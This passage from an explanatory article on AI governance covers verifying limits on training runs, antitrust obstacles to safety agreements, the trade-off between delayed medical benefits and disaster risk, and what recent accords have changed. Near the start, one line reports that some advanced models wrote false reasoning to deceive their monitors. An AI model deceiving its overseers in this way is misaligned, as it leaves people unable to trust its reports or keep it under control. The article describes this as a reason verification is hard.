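- They can't be sure that nobody has copied a model's weights, which fit on ordinary storage drives.
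- They can't fully trust a model's answers about itself, since some advanced models have reportedly written false reasoning to deceive the people monitoring them.

Inspectors who see enough to verify a promise may also see enough to steal the method. Companies already worry about this with evaluators from their own country, and neither the US nor the Chinese government would welcome the other's engineers in its best laboratory. A neutral team could check chips and power meters without reading any code, which would be enough to enforce a limit on very large training runs but not a limit on capability. The two governments could start by limiting training runs, though companies would then have a strong incentive to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

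### Competition law

Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The main obstacle in the US is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reason. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to train any new models before March, customers would get fewer new products, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel.

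An agreement on how to test whether AI models can help with biological weapons carries much less antitrust risk, because each company can still compete on price, quality and timing. Courts normally weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. The accord's regular meetings on best practices are also lower-risk, provided that nobody uses them to agree on release dates.

Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty by setting the speed limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It could also exempt specific safety agreements, or the Justice Department could say in advance that it would not challenge one. Under an exemption, companies could use safety as an excuse to protect their profits, as Le Pogam fears, so the agreement should be public and open to new competitors on the same terms.

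Competition law explains why companies haven't agreed on a common delay, but it doesn't prevent any of them from delaying alone. It also doesn't apply to a treaty between governments.

### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI development could delay cures for diseases. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he takes the risk of delay seriously because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

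The disagreement depends on how likely people think a disaster is. Suppose that better AI would eventually save 20 million lives a year and that a one-year slowdown would delay this benefit by a year. The delay would then lead to 20 million deaths, or 0.25% of a world population of eight billion. The slowdown would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. People who put that chance at 10% will easily accept that a slowdown could do this, but people who put it at 0.1% can't, because even removing the danger completely would save only 8 million lives on average.

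This calculation probably exaggerates the harm from delay. Scientists could keep using the models they already have, and clinical trials would take years anyway, so a year's delay in AI need not delay every medicine by a year. The calculation also leaves out later generations, who would lose everything in such a disaster. But an extra year might achieve little if companies didn't use it for safety work. A speed limit that didn't require safety research would be hard to justify to a patient waiting for treatment.

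### Has any agreement slowed anyone down?

In the clearest delay since September, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January and put general releases of new frontier models on hold, according to Freedom Bunker. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January. No agreement required these steps, which Amodei presents as voluntary examples of the law he wants. OpenAI's earlier pauses followed security failures, not agreements.

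Google signed the accord and then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The accord sets no limit on releases, so these didn't break it. They suggest that signing made little difference to Google's schedule, although outsiders can't know whether an audit delayed one of the models by a week.

The agreements may have changed safety practice in ways that don't affect speed. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, and the accord calls for outside audits of the other signatories. These measures could matter later, since companies can't enforce a slowdown on one another until somebody can check compliance. Two months is also a short time for a voluntary agreement to affect a training run planned long before.

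No government is known to have reduced its spending on advanced AI because of an agreement. South Korea's parliament approved the funding for the country's AI chips, data and talent on 2 December, after all three documents had appeared.

The US government has done more to slow Chinese developers through restrictions than through negotiation. Its licence rule for chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Moonshot reportedly expects that losing those chips entirely would delay it far longer than any company has voluntarily agreed to wait.
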